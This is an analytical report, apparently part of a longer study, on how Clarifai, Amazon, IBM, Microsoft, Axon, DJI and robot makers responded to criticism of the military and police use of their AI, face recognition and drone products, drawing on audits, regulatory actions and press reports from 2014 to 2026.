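In September 2014 Zeiler emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for pictures, writing that he had "just realized that OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". The site's founders, who had invested in Clarifai, agreed. According to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photographs, along with demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, and OkCupid set no limits on how it could use the data. OkCupid's privacy policy promised not to share personal information with this kind of outside company without telling users and letting them opt out, but OkCupid did neither.

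After the Times article, OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false. The FTC opened an investigation and had to go to court to make OkCupid turn over information. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement and listed terms that bar OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. The companies paid no fine and, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos*, admitted no wrongdoing. The listed terms do not bind Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of anything.

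On 7 April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the OkCupid photographs. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

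The regulator's case ended with Clarifai deleting pictures and models, while the criticism of 2018 and 2019 had brought a blog post, a subsidiary, two transfers and a promised ethics department, and the military work had continued throughout. But this comparison overstates the regulator's influence, because deleting pictures collected in 2014 probably did Clarifai little harm by 2026, whereas leaving Maven would have meant losing its largest contract. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, so it may have deleted software that it had retired years before. Outsiders cannot inspect the deletion, although a company takes a greater risk in misleading a federal agency than in misleading the readers of its blog. The case also took seven years and began with a newspaper story, so criticism contributed to the outcome.

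The FTC had a case because OkCupid had broken a written promise to its users, but Clarifai had published no promise about weapons. If it decided early on to avoid military work, it did so only in a conversation among staff, and nobody outside could enforce that decision. Had the company published a policy against military sales and then secretly joined Maven, customers might have had grounds to complain of deception, which gives cautious vendors a reason to avoid making promises.

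### Clarifai's defence work since Maven

Clarifai later won more government work. From April 2022 to July 2023 it had a contract with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, for software to help work out where a picture was taken. The Army agreed to test its labelling tool on data for night-vision and other sensors, according to Defense Advancement's *Clarifai Signs Agreement for Large-scale Data Labeling*. Clarifai cited Maven as a credential in November 2024 when it announced a partnership with the data company Crimson Phoenix. Asian Surveying & Mapping quoted Zeiler as saying the company had for years helped the defence industry make better use of computer vision "in battle and intelligence". This was far plainer than anything in his 2018 post, and by then he was addressing military buyers.

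Clarifai (2025) announced that the Air Force Research Laboratory had hired it in April 2025 to reduce analysts' workload by automatically identifying and labelling objects in full-motion video. Maven began with a very similar task in 2017. Clarifai also said its software could run on SIPR and JWICS, the American government's secret and top-secret networks.

In March 2026 the laboratory made another award, worth up to $1,249,676 over 21 months, for using AI to get more intelligence from imagery, according to HigherGov's *FA864926P0013* (2026). Per month, that is about a twentieth of what Liu said Maven had paid. Public records may miss classified work and subcontracts, so the company's total defence income could be much higher.

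In May 2026 the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius (2026) announced that it was hiring Zeiler and Clarifai's core engineers and licensing Clarifai's software for running AI models efficiently. The agreement excludes Clarifai's older computer vision models and everything connected with its American government and defence programmes, as Zeiler confirmed in Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026). Neither company explained the exclusion or said who would run those programmes. The Air Force award from March continues until December 2027.

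## The pauses on selling facial recognition to police, 2018 to 2026

Police facial recognition was easier for critics to examine than Project Maven's software, which they could not test because the Pentagon kept it to itself. Amazon sold its service, Rekognition, to anyone who opened an account, so starting in 2018 researchers and campaigners ran it on photographs they chose and published the errors. For two years the vendors responded with rebuttals and better software. Then, within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on supplying the technology.

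### Scores, thresholds and large databases

Face-matching software finds the face in a picture, converts it into a list of numbers and compares that list with one made from another picture. The result is a similarity score, which runs from 0 to 100 on Amazon's Rekognition. According to *Rekognition face matching*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, the customer, not the software, decides whether two pictures show the same person. The customer can count every score above a chosen threshold as a match, look at the pictures, or do both.

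Lowering the threshold for a match helps police find more of the people they are looking for, but it also returns more innocent people who look similar.

Police usually compare one face with a whole collection of arrest photographs, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the collection. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability f, a search of N photographs returns N × f false matches on average. It returns at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, if the comparisons are independent. If f is one in a million, a search of 25,000 photographs produces a false match about 2.5% of the time, and a search of a million photographs about 63% of the time.

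The same companies also sold face analysis, which guesses someone's sex or age from a single picture. The early audits tested this rather than facial recognition, which limits what they can prove about police work.

### The audits

The first widely read test was *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), by a researcher at the MIT Media Lab and another at Microsoft. It measured how well three commercial services told men from women. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% or more of existing test sets, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker.

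In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM, but for darker-skinned women they were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. No service had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Because the African portraits were often of poorer quality, the researchers repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and both skin groups were well represented. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

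The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Raji retested the same three services in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each company's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
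|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. This is probably some evidence that public naming works, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so either might have improved just as fast from a worse start. *Saving Face* (2020) also suggests that naming works. It tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, and found notably larger disparities in gender classification for Clarifai, the only one of the three that no public audit had examined on that task. The criticism of Clarifai over Maven had been about who bought its software, which gave the company no reason to fix these disparities.

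Buolamwini and Gebru studied software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from finding that person in a police database, and they left identification to later work. In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, reported how well 189 algorithms could check whether two pictures show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing.

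Vendors can fix error rates. Microsoft could cut its gap in error rates to 1.5 points without losing a customer, and doing so made the product better for any police force that wanted it. This was no reassurance to people who feared that the police would use face recognition to follow protesters, because a more accurate system does that better.

### The test on Congress

In July 2018 the ACLU turned the debate to the accuracy of face matching. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the group had loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for every sitting member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. The software matched 28 members to pictures of other people. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

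With 28 cases, a gap that large would arise by chance between 1% and 2% of the time. Arrest photographs in America over-represent Black people, so a Black member of Congress had more potential lookalikes in the collection. The gap therefore does not by itself show that Rekognition was worse at telling Black faces apart. The cause matters for fixing the software, but much less to the person an officer stops.

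A larger collection also produces more false matches. The 28 falsely matched members were about 5% of the 535, which works out to roughly one false match for every 480,000 comparisons. At the same error rate, a collection ten times larger would have produced false matches for about 42% of the members.

### Amazon's answer about thresholds

The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%. An Amazon spokesperson said this was fine for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that the company guided police to set "at least 95% or higher", according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Matt Wood, who ran machine learning at Amazon's cloud division, gave the figure as 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) and said police used Rekognition almost exclusively to narrow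 the field for human review. Amazon also reran the test with more photographs and reported that misidentifications fell to zero.

Amazon was right about false matches. Comparitech's *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians* reports a 2020 repeat of the ACLU's test. At an 80% confidence threshold, Rekognition wrongly matched an average of 32 of 530 American lawmakers to arrest photographs, about 6%. At 95% and above, it wrongly matched none of the American lawmakers and none of the 1,429 British politicians.

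That test could not measure how many correct matches the higher setting would miss, because the politicians were not in the arrest photographs. At 99%, deputies in Washington County, Oregon, would have missed at least one. A slide from the sheriff's office showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03, Gizmodo reported.

Even a high threshold does not eliminate false matches when the database is large enough. AWS cites a laboratory test, using clear, well-lit pictures and a threshold of 95, in which the software correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of non-matching pairs in every demographic group. That is up to 1.2 false matches per million comparisons for the worst group. At that rate, a search of a million faces would return about one wrong person on average. Security cameras rarely take pictures as good as those in the test.

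Amazon was inconsistent about what confidence threshold it advised customers to use for face matches. *About-Face*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, traces the advice over ten months. An Amazon blog post written with a police client had used 85% in an example of finding persons of interest. After the ACLU's test, Amazon gave the figure as 95% and then, the same day, as 99%. The ACLU also found a page on Amazon's site that used 80% for verifying people by their faces.

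A spokesperson for Washington County, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." Deputies saw the five closest faces for each search, whatever the scores, and according to Futurism they never saw the scores. POGO found that Amazon had helped the county design this arrangement. When Gizmodo asked, Amazon said that ignoring the 99% threshold was not irresponsible use, and an executive defended the practice by saying that people reviewed every lead.

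The sheriff's office made the same argument, and it has some force. Its policy barred deputies from acting on a search result alone, and investigators have always worked from weak leads. But a list of five faces normally includes at least four people other than the suspect, and all five are wrong if he is not in the database. The software picks these people because they resemble the suspect, so they are the ones a human reviewer will find hardest to rule out. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that more than 150 officers ran more than 1,000 searches in 2018, according to the county's logs, and that the county credited the searches with dozens of arrests. Nobody published how many people on the lists officers had wrongly pursued.

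Amazon also cited the confidence threshold in its response to the follow-up audit, although that audit had tested gender classification. IBM's earlier results show how a threshold can lower the error rate in such a test. In its own replication of *Gender Shades*, IBM counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, and it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Outside researchers measured 16.97%. Both figures can be correct, but IBM's excludes faces that its software classified with less confidence, and Buolamwini and Gebru had found that the software's confidence was lowest for darker-skinned women.

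The AWS contract terms in force in May 2026 included four rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. None set a threshold, so those terms did not make Amazon's advice binding.

### Microsoft before the pause

Microsoft took a different position from Amazon early on. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, told a conference at Stanford that the company had turned down a California police agency that wanted to use face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan anyone they pulled over. Smith said that software trained mostly on pictures of white men would lead officers to detain innocent women and members of minorities more often. By then Microsoft had nearly closed the gap in the gender audit. Smith evidently did not think this made its face matching safe for traffic stops, and he was right to distinguish the audit results from the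 safety of matching.

The refusal counts as a deployment change if Smith's account is accurate. He did not name the agency, so outsiders cannot tell whether it bought facial recognition from another company. He also said that Microsoft had agreed to supply an American prison with it, because the company thought the setting limited the risk.

In June 2019 Microsoft's venture fund joined a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company. That October NBC News reported that the Israeli military was using AnyVision's software to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft hired a former US attorney general, Eric Holder, to investigate. In March 2020 the two companies announced that Holder's team had found the software in use at border crossings but had found no evidence that it powered a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank. Microsoft sold its stake anyway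 and stopped taking minority stakes in companies that sell face recognition, saying that such investments gave it too little oversight.

Microsoft's sale of its stake in AnyVision did not end any use of the software. AnyVision kept its customers, raised $235 million from other investors in 2021 and renamed itself Oosto. Microsoft's stated reason for selling was sound, since a small shareholder cannot audit a customer's cameras, but selling left it with even less influence.

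### Four days in June 2020

By Snow's count, Amazon employees, shareholders, nearly 70 civil rights groups, more than 400 academics and 150,000 members of the public had asked Amazon by mid-2018 to stop supplying face recognition to government. Few of the objections came from paying customers, as had been the case with Maven. More than 70 AI researchers joined the call in 2019. Shareholders rejected proposals about Rekognition that year and again on 27 May 2020.

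Two days before that second vote, a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, and protests against police racism were spreading across the country. Amazon announced its pause sixteen days after Floyd's death. Pisani (2020) wrote in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company "did not say why it took action now". The audits had been public for more than two years without producing a pause, but they had made face recognition an obvious target once the protests began.

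IBM went first, on 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He set no end date. He added that IBM opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or human rights violations. Some reports described this as a ban on police sales, including Security Sales & Integration's *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year*, which reported that IBM would stop providing the technology to police departments. But Krishna's sentence about the product did not mention police. IBM withdrew its general purpose software from every buyer and remained free to build other kinds for anyone, including police.

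On 10 June Amazon announced its pause in a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Three organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU replied that the threat to civil rights would "not disappear in a year", and also asked Amazon to stop selling its Ring home cameras, whose footage police used.

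On 11 June, Smith said Microsoft had not been selling the technology to police and had no plans to until there was a national law, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*. Microsoft's promise covered police departments in the United States, but not prisons, foreign police or federal agencies. Emails that the ACLU released a few days later showed that Microsoft had pitched face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018. Amazon had pitched Rekognition to Immigration and Customs Enforcement in the summer of 2018, and its moratorium announcement did not mention federal agencies.

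### Amazon's pause since 2020

The Washington County sheriff's office reportedly suspended its Rekognition searches once Amazon announced its pause. Orlando, the other well-known police user, had already dropped its trial of Rekognition on live cameras in July 2019 after technical problems.

In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely, without explanation, and the moratorium was still in the company's terms in May 2026. Amazon's June 2020 announcement had referred to "police use" without qualification, but Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms and found that wording limiting the moratorium to criminal investigations first appeared sixteen days later, on 26 June. Amazon used the narrower wording when it described the moratorium to shareholders in 2022.

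The moratorium in the 2026 terms covers face comparison "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", with an exception for missing persons. The terms also set four rules for law enforcement agencies. A trained person must decide whether to act on an identification, staff must have training, and the agency must publish a description of its use. Except in an emergency, the agency also may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a warrant. The terms define a law enforcement agency as a government body whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, but the moratorium clause does not define a police department.

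Federal agencies such as the FBI still appear to be allowed to use Rekognition to match faces in criminal investigations, if they follow the four rules. If the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency, those rules would apply to almost nothing.

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in a Justice Department inventory of AI projects, under the name "Project Tyr". The FBI planned to adapt it to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images. Most of that is object recognition, which the moratorium never covered and which customers can use without access to the face functions. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium applied to the FBI and whether the company had restricted the bureau's access to face matching. Amazon answered neither question. It said that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach and that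 it had not relaxed the moratorium. The FBI declined to comment. The public record does not show that the FBI matched faces with Rekognition, or that Amazon would have to stop it from doing so.

Charles Forrest, a former employee, made a more serious accusation in a British employment case. He claimed that Rekognition had been run against millions of mugshots in the UK's Police National Database. Amazon denied any breach. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* noted that the documents were unverified and that some seemed to treat any purchase from Amazon's cloud as a purchase of Rekognition.

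### IBM and Microsoft since 2020

In August 2023, The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract from the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that would let police and immigration officials search for people by face as well as by fingerprint. Rights groups accused IBM of going back on its word. IBM replied that it still offered no "general purpose" face recognition, that the platform identified suspects against a stored database, and that it could not take in video, which scanning a crowd would require.

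IBM's reply is consistent with its letter, in which it ruled out a product for general sale but not building one for a single government. IBM also condemned mass surveillance in the letter, but that doesn't include searching for one suspect at a time. Still, a reader in 2020 could reasonably have taken the letter as a promise to stay out of police face matching, and three years later IBM was selling it to a government. IBM's response counts as reputational because it had no known police customer to lose when it wrote the letter.

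Microsoft wrote its promise into its contracts. They bar police departments in the United States from using the face recognition features in its Azure cloud, and bar other customers from letting those departments use them. The second rule covers resellers that run searches for the police. In June 2022 Microsoft also began requiring customers to apply for access to the features. New customers had to describe their intended use and get approval first, and existing customers had a year to apply. At the same time Microsoft withdrew the tools that guessed people's emotions, sex and age, including the kind *Gender Shades* had tested.

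In 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to its Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. The first version appeared to bar American police from the service. Microsoft called that a mistake and limited the ban to facial recognition. The revised terms also forbid police anywhere from running live facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings. Axon, which makes most American police body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to add face matching to them.

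The application process depends on applicants telling the truth, and Microsoft does not publish whom it has refused. No police department is known to have lost access under these rules, so if they have had any effect, it was to prevent sales.

### The suppliers that did not pause

Amazon, IBM and Microsoft were never the main suppliers of police face matching. Police searched state and FBI databases with systems from contractors such as Cognitec, Idemia and NEC, according to *Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police* (2019). These companies do not publish their share of the police market, but search counts give some idea of the proportions. By POGO's figure, the FBI's programme averaged more than 4,000 searches a month, or at least 48,000 a year, compared with about 1,000 in Washington County.

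None of these contractors announced a pause in June 2020. Two weeks after Amazon's announcement, the public learned of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had arrested that January for a theft he had not committed, after a face search returned his driving licence photograph. The search software came from DataWorks Plus and used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing, so a pause by all three of the famous companies a year earlier would not have prevented the arrest.

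Clearview AI, a New York start-up, treated the pauses as a sales opportunity. It had copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites, which let police search for people who had never been arrested. The New York Times brought the company to wide attention in January 2020, when Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service in the past year. When its larger rivals withdrew, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company still believed in its mission and would carry on. In 2023 he told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million Clearview searches. That is the company's own figure, but even if it is several times too high, it far exceeds any known police use of Rekognition.

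Clearview did not necessarily take Amazon's customers. Its appeal was that it supplied photographs, while Rekognition customers had to load their own. If Washington County replaced its Rekognition searches, it more likely turned to the older contractors.

### What the laws did

City and state laws restricted the buyer, so they applied whichever company supplied the software. San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in May 2019, a year before the vendors acted, and Somerville and Oakland followed that summer. Boston did the same in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public. A San Francisco police officer could not lawfully have used NEC or Clearview software in place of Rekognition.

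Police found ways around some of these bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The known requests were few, and they came to light because police keep records that reporters can demand, whereas a vendor that breaks its own promise does not have to keep such records.

Legal bans can also expire or be relaxed. California's three-year ban on face recognition in body cameras expired at the start of 2023. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022 in response to rising crime. Amazon's moratorium has so far outlasted both, to the company's credit, though Amazon could end it at any time without a vote or a hearing.

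Both Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for Congress, which has passed no national law on police face recognition. They also had preferences about what such a law should say. Microsoft had backed a Washington State law, signed in March 2020, that allows police to use face recognition under conditions such as public reports and, for some kinds of surveillance, a warrant. The ACLU opposed the law and wanted a moratorium. A company that pauses sales until there is regulation may benefit the public in the meantime, and may also gain influence over how permissive the regulation is.

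The clearest limit on a vendor's sales came from a lawsuit. In 2020 the ACLU sued Clearview under a 2008 Illinois law that forbids companies to collect people's face data without consent. In a court-enforceable settlement in May 2022, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to sell to police or any other state or local agency in Illinois for five years, until 2027.

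## Police cameras, drones and robots, 2019 to 2026

Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, ruled out face matching on its police body cameras in June 2019, a year before the pauses at IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2025 it began testing the feature with working officers.

A company that sells cameras, drones or robots has a different problem from one that sells access to software, because the buyer owns the device and can attach something to it or resell it. The maker can sometimes still change the device through software updates, but these can add capabilities as easily as remove them.

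### What Axon's ethics board asked for

Axon set up an outside board in April 2018 to advise it on AI products for police. Before the board had met, more than 40 campaign groups wrote to its members to object, saying that Axon's products must not "amplify racial inequities in policing", according to Fortune. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The eleven who served in 2019 included lawyers, technologists and people from law enforcement. Axon paid each of them up to $15,000 a year and was free to ignore their advice.

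The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes an early disagreement between the board and Axon about control. Axon said that it could not dictate how police used its products and could not feasibly patrol misuse. The board replied that Axon already controlled some of that use, and urged it to build products that police could not easily misuse and that outsiders could audit. The board also insisted that Axon's real customer was the community a police force serves. That community pays for the cameras through its taxes but does not sign the contract.

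The board then considered three uses of face matching that it thought might be fairly uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had enrolled them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. It approved none of them. Body cameras move and film faces at bad angles and in poor light, so accuracy figures from good photographs were a poor guide to how well matching would work. The members worried most about false matches with the wanted list, because an alert could prime an officer for a hostile encounter with an innocent person.

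They asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching at all, either for cameras or for Axon Evidence, its online store of police footage. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes Rick Smith, the chief executive, as ruling out only "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". That left Axon free to continue its research, put face matching in other products and reverse the decision later. The board accepted the answer anyway. In Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*, Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, applauded Axon for acting consistently with its concerns about accuracy and bias.

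Privacy campaigners wanted companies to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras even if the software improved. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* cites research that people are less likely to seek help from police who can identify them on sight.

Still, the 2019 decision had a practical effect. No Axon camera matched faces for more than six years, although police agencies had wanted the feature, as Smith (2025) later acknowledged in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. Axon's closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it too could add face matching to its cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it for proactive identification. Axon's decision counts as a limited deployment change, since police could still take a picture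 from the footage and search for it with another company's software.

### The Taser drone

The board lasted until June 2022. For more than a year its members had studied Project ION, a plan to mount a Taser on a drone. That spring they voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might spare them from firing a gun. They also listed the controls they would want if Axon went ahead anyway.

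On 2 June, soon after gunmen had killed shoppers in Buffalo and schoolchildren in Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places in advance, along with cameras streaming live video. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers, and that the company's ethics board had never considered the drone as an answer to mass shootings.

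Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had pleaded with the company to hold back, that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem, and that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. They had warned the company for years against real-time, persistent surveillance.

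Several news reports credited the resignations with stopping the project, and the headline of PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* places the halt after them. But ADN America reported that Smith backed down on Sunday 5 June, the day before the letter, and quoted him as acting "in light of feedback". He may well have known the letter was coming, though the wider public reaction could also explain his decision. The resignations were probably part of the cause, but the dates do not prove it.

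Smith again worded his statement carefully. Futurism quoted him as saying Axon was "pausing work on this project and refocusing" on consultation, and he kept defending the idea. No police force had yet used the drone. By September 2023 Axon had bought a military drone maker, The Markup reported. The purchase did not revive the Taser drone, but it left Axon better able to build one.

The public also lost a source of information. The members who resigned had made the 8 to 4 vote public and had just begun writing a public report on the drone. They also listed steps Axon had taken on their advice, including withdrawing a tool that collected data from social media, which outsiders would have struggled to learn about otherwise. Axon now takes advice from an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it describes as independent.

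### Face matching returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced that they were testing face matching on body cameras. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and wrote, "This is not a launch." He argued that the software had become much more accurate, that rules for its use were clearer and that police wanted it. He also cited a poll in which 78% of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people, and another in which 84% of British respondents believed that police already used it. The British figure measures awareness rather than approval, and the American figure does not show that people want face recognition used on every patrol.

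*AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, describes a trial in which about 50 officers wore the cameras, only in daylight. The trial was due to end that month. One list held 6,341 people whom police had flagged under categories such as "violent or assaultive" or "escape risk", and another held 724 people with serious warrants. Officers got no alert when the software found a match. Trained colleagues reviewed the results later, so a false match could not lead to a stop on the spot. Police said live alerts might follow later.

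A search from a moving camera can produce more false matches than a search for one suspect because it checks many more faces. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, and 50 officers each film 100 faces in a day. Comparing those 5,000 faces with a list of about 7,000 people takes 35 million comparisons, which would produce about 35 false matches a day. Smith promised to tune the system so that it would rarely name the wrong person, even if that meant missing people on the list, but he gave no error rate.

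Most of what the board had wanted in 2019 was still missing.

| The board's condition in 2019 | The Edmonton trial |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, equal across races and sexes | Axon reported progress but published no test results, and it acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| No system that police can fully customise | Axon promised human review of every match, but each agency chooses who goes on its list |
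| An open, democratic decision before adoption | The police commission, which oversees the force, raised no objection in September 2025; the public learned of the trial in December |
| Evidence of benefit before any product | Axon and the police ran the trial partly to look for that evidence |

Axon could answer that the last condition is circular, because only a field trial can show what the software does in the field. Friedman told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea," but he first wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations and local legislators to debate the matter. EFF objected that Axon had continued researching face matching after saying it would pause. Smith's wording in 2019 had allowed the research, though someone who read only that year's headlines would not have expected it.

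Axon did not build the face-matching model and would not say who had. CBC News obtained documents that identified the supplier as Corsight AI, an Israeli company, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The documents also recorded a "critical fault" that stopped the matching for a week, after which Edmonton police asked for three more weeks. Essex Police in England had paused its own use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

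Alberta's privacy commissioner received the Edmonton police force's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement and warned that she had not approved the trial. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission. Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, argued that the trial had no legal basis. Ben Henderson, the police commission's chair, disputed this. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson called the trial probably the most high-risk programme of its kind she had seen in Canada.

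In mid-April 2026 the commissioner was still reviewing the project, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), and Henderson expected a police report before any further step. Unpublished's *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (2026) reports that Canada's federal police, who had chosen Axon over Motorola for their body cameras, were testing Axon's report-writing software that month but said they would not test its face recognition.

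Fusus, the Axon platform that gathers live camera feeds for police, had no face recognition in February, according to Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026). On 24 October Axon (2026) announced a new camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. One version will scan a driving licence and check for warrants, but this does not solve the board's problem of drivers who have forgotten their licence. Axon did not mention face matching in the announcement, but said the extra power would support "current and future AI features". Axon may therefore be able to add face matching later with only new software on cameras that police already wear.

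### DJI and the war in Ukraine

DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of consumer drones. Its small quadcopters carry good cameras, so soldiers can use them to direct artillery, and can also rig them to drop grenades. Both sides flew DJI drones from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

In March, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked DJI to block the drones that Russian forces were using. Ukrainians also complained about AeroScope, a DJI receiver that locates nearby DJI drones and their pilots. Russian forces could use it to target Ukrainian operators.

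DJI replied that it could not switch off individual drones, but that it could set up geofencing, a software limit on where drones will fly, over the whole country if Ukraine formally asked. The offer was nearly useless to the government that had complained, because the limit would have applied to every DJI drone there, including those that Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers depended on. DJI's remaining control was blunt because its software could restrict drones by location but not by who was flying them.

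MediaMarkt, a German electronics chain, took DJI's products off its shelves that month, citing reports that the Russian army was using them. DJI denied supporting the Russian military. This is one of the few cases in which a business customer penalized a vendor over weapons use.

On 26 April DJI temporarily suspended its business in both Russia and Ukraine, saying it was reviewing its legal obligations. A spokesman said the company abhorred the use of its drones to cause harm and wanted to help ensure that nobody flew them in combat. Treating both countries alike let DJI avoid taking a side, but it also cut off official sales to Ukraine, the country under attack.

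Battlefield use of the drones did not visibly fall. Buyers could get them from shops and resellers in other countries, and a quadcopter is small enough to carry in a backpack. In March 2023 The New York Times reported, based on Russian customs data, that more than $12 million worth of Chinese drones and parts, including DJI's, had reached Russia since the invasion. Two months later the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, which would have required a plentiful supply.

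The suspension may still have had some effect, because without it these figures might have been higher or the drones cheaper. But there is no public evidence that it stopped any use, so it counts as a reputational response. China's government could restrict supply more than DJI could, because its rules bind every Chinese maker and exporter. From September 2023 it required licences to export certain drones and parts, and banned exports of civilian drones for military purposes.

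### The robot makers' promise

Walking robots raised the same problem on a smaller scale. In October 2021 Ghost Robotics, an American company, let a partner show one of its four-legged robots with a rifle on its back at a US Army trade show. A year later Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree published an open letter against arming robots of this type. They promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible", and that they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

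None of the signatories was known for selling armed robots, and Ghost Robotics had not signed, so the signatories gave up little business. But arming a walking robot takes little more than a mount and a remote trigger, so the promise mattered mainly as a commitment to police customers.

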